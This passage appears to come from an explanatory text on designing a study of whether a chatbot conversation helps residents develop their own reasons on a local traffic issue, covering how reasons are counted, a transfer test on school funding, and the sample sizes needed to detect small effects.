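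Average scores can conceal differences between residents. Two residents wrote answer A before the session and answer B after it, so their scores rose by the same amount. Two weeks later, one wrote answer A again, while the other still mentioned cleaner air and safer streets. According to the transcript, the chatbot had brought up cleaner air but she had thought of safer streets herself, so only the second reason counts. When a researcher asked what she would think if the streets turned out to be no safer, she said her opposition would rise from 7 to 8 out of 10. She therefore gained one reason, and the other resident gained none.

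Some of the 1.6 discarded reasons still had value, because the rows measure slightly different things. If someone learned from the chatbot that most shoppers come by bus, and still remembers it two weeks later, she is better informed even though the strict count excludes that reason. A researcher who wants to know whether an aid informs people should use the row before such reasons are removed, where the difference is 0.7. A researcher who wants to know whether people came up with more reasons of their own that matter to them should use the last row.

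At the two-week test, the researchers also ask everyone to answer a question about school funding without help. If the chatbot group gave 0.3 more reasons than the comparison group, that would be some evidence of a habit that carries over to other issues. If there were no difference, the conversation probably only helped people think about cars.

A trial with these checks has to be much larger than one without them. If gains have a standard deviation of two reasons, a trial needs about 17 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.0 between groups, but about 390 per group for a difference of 0.4. If a third of participants don't return, researchers have to start with nearly 1,200 in total. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for a measured difference of 0.4 would run from about 0.1 to 0.7.
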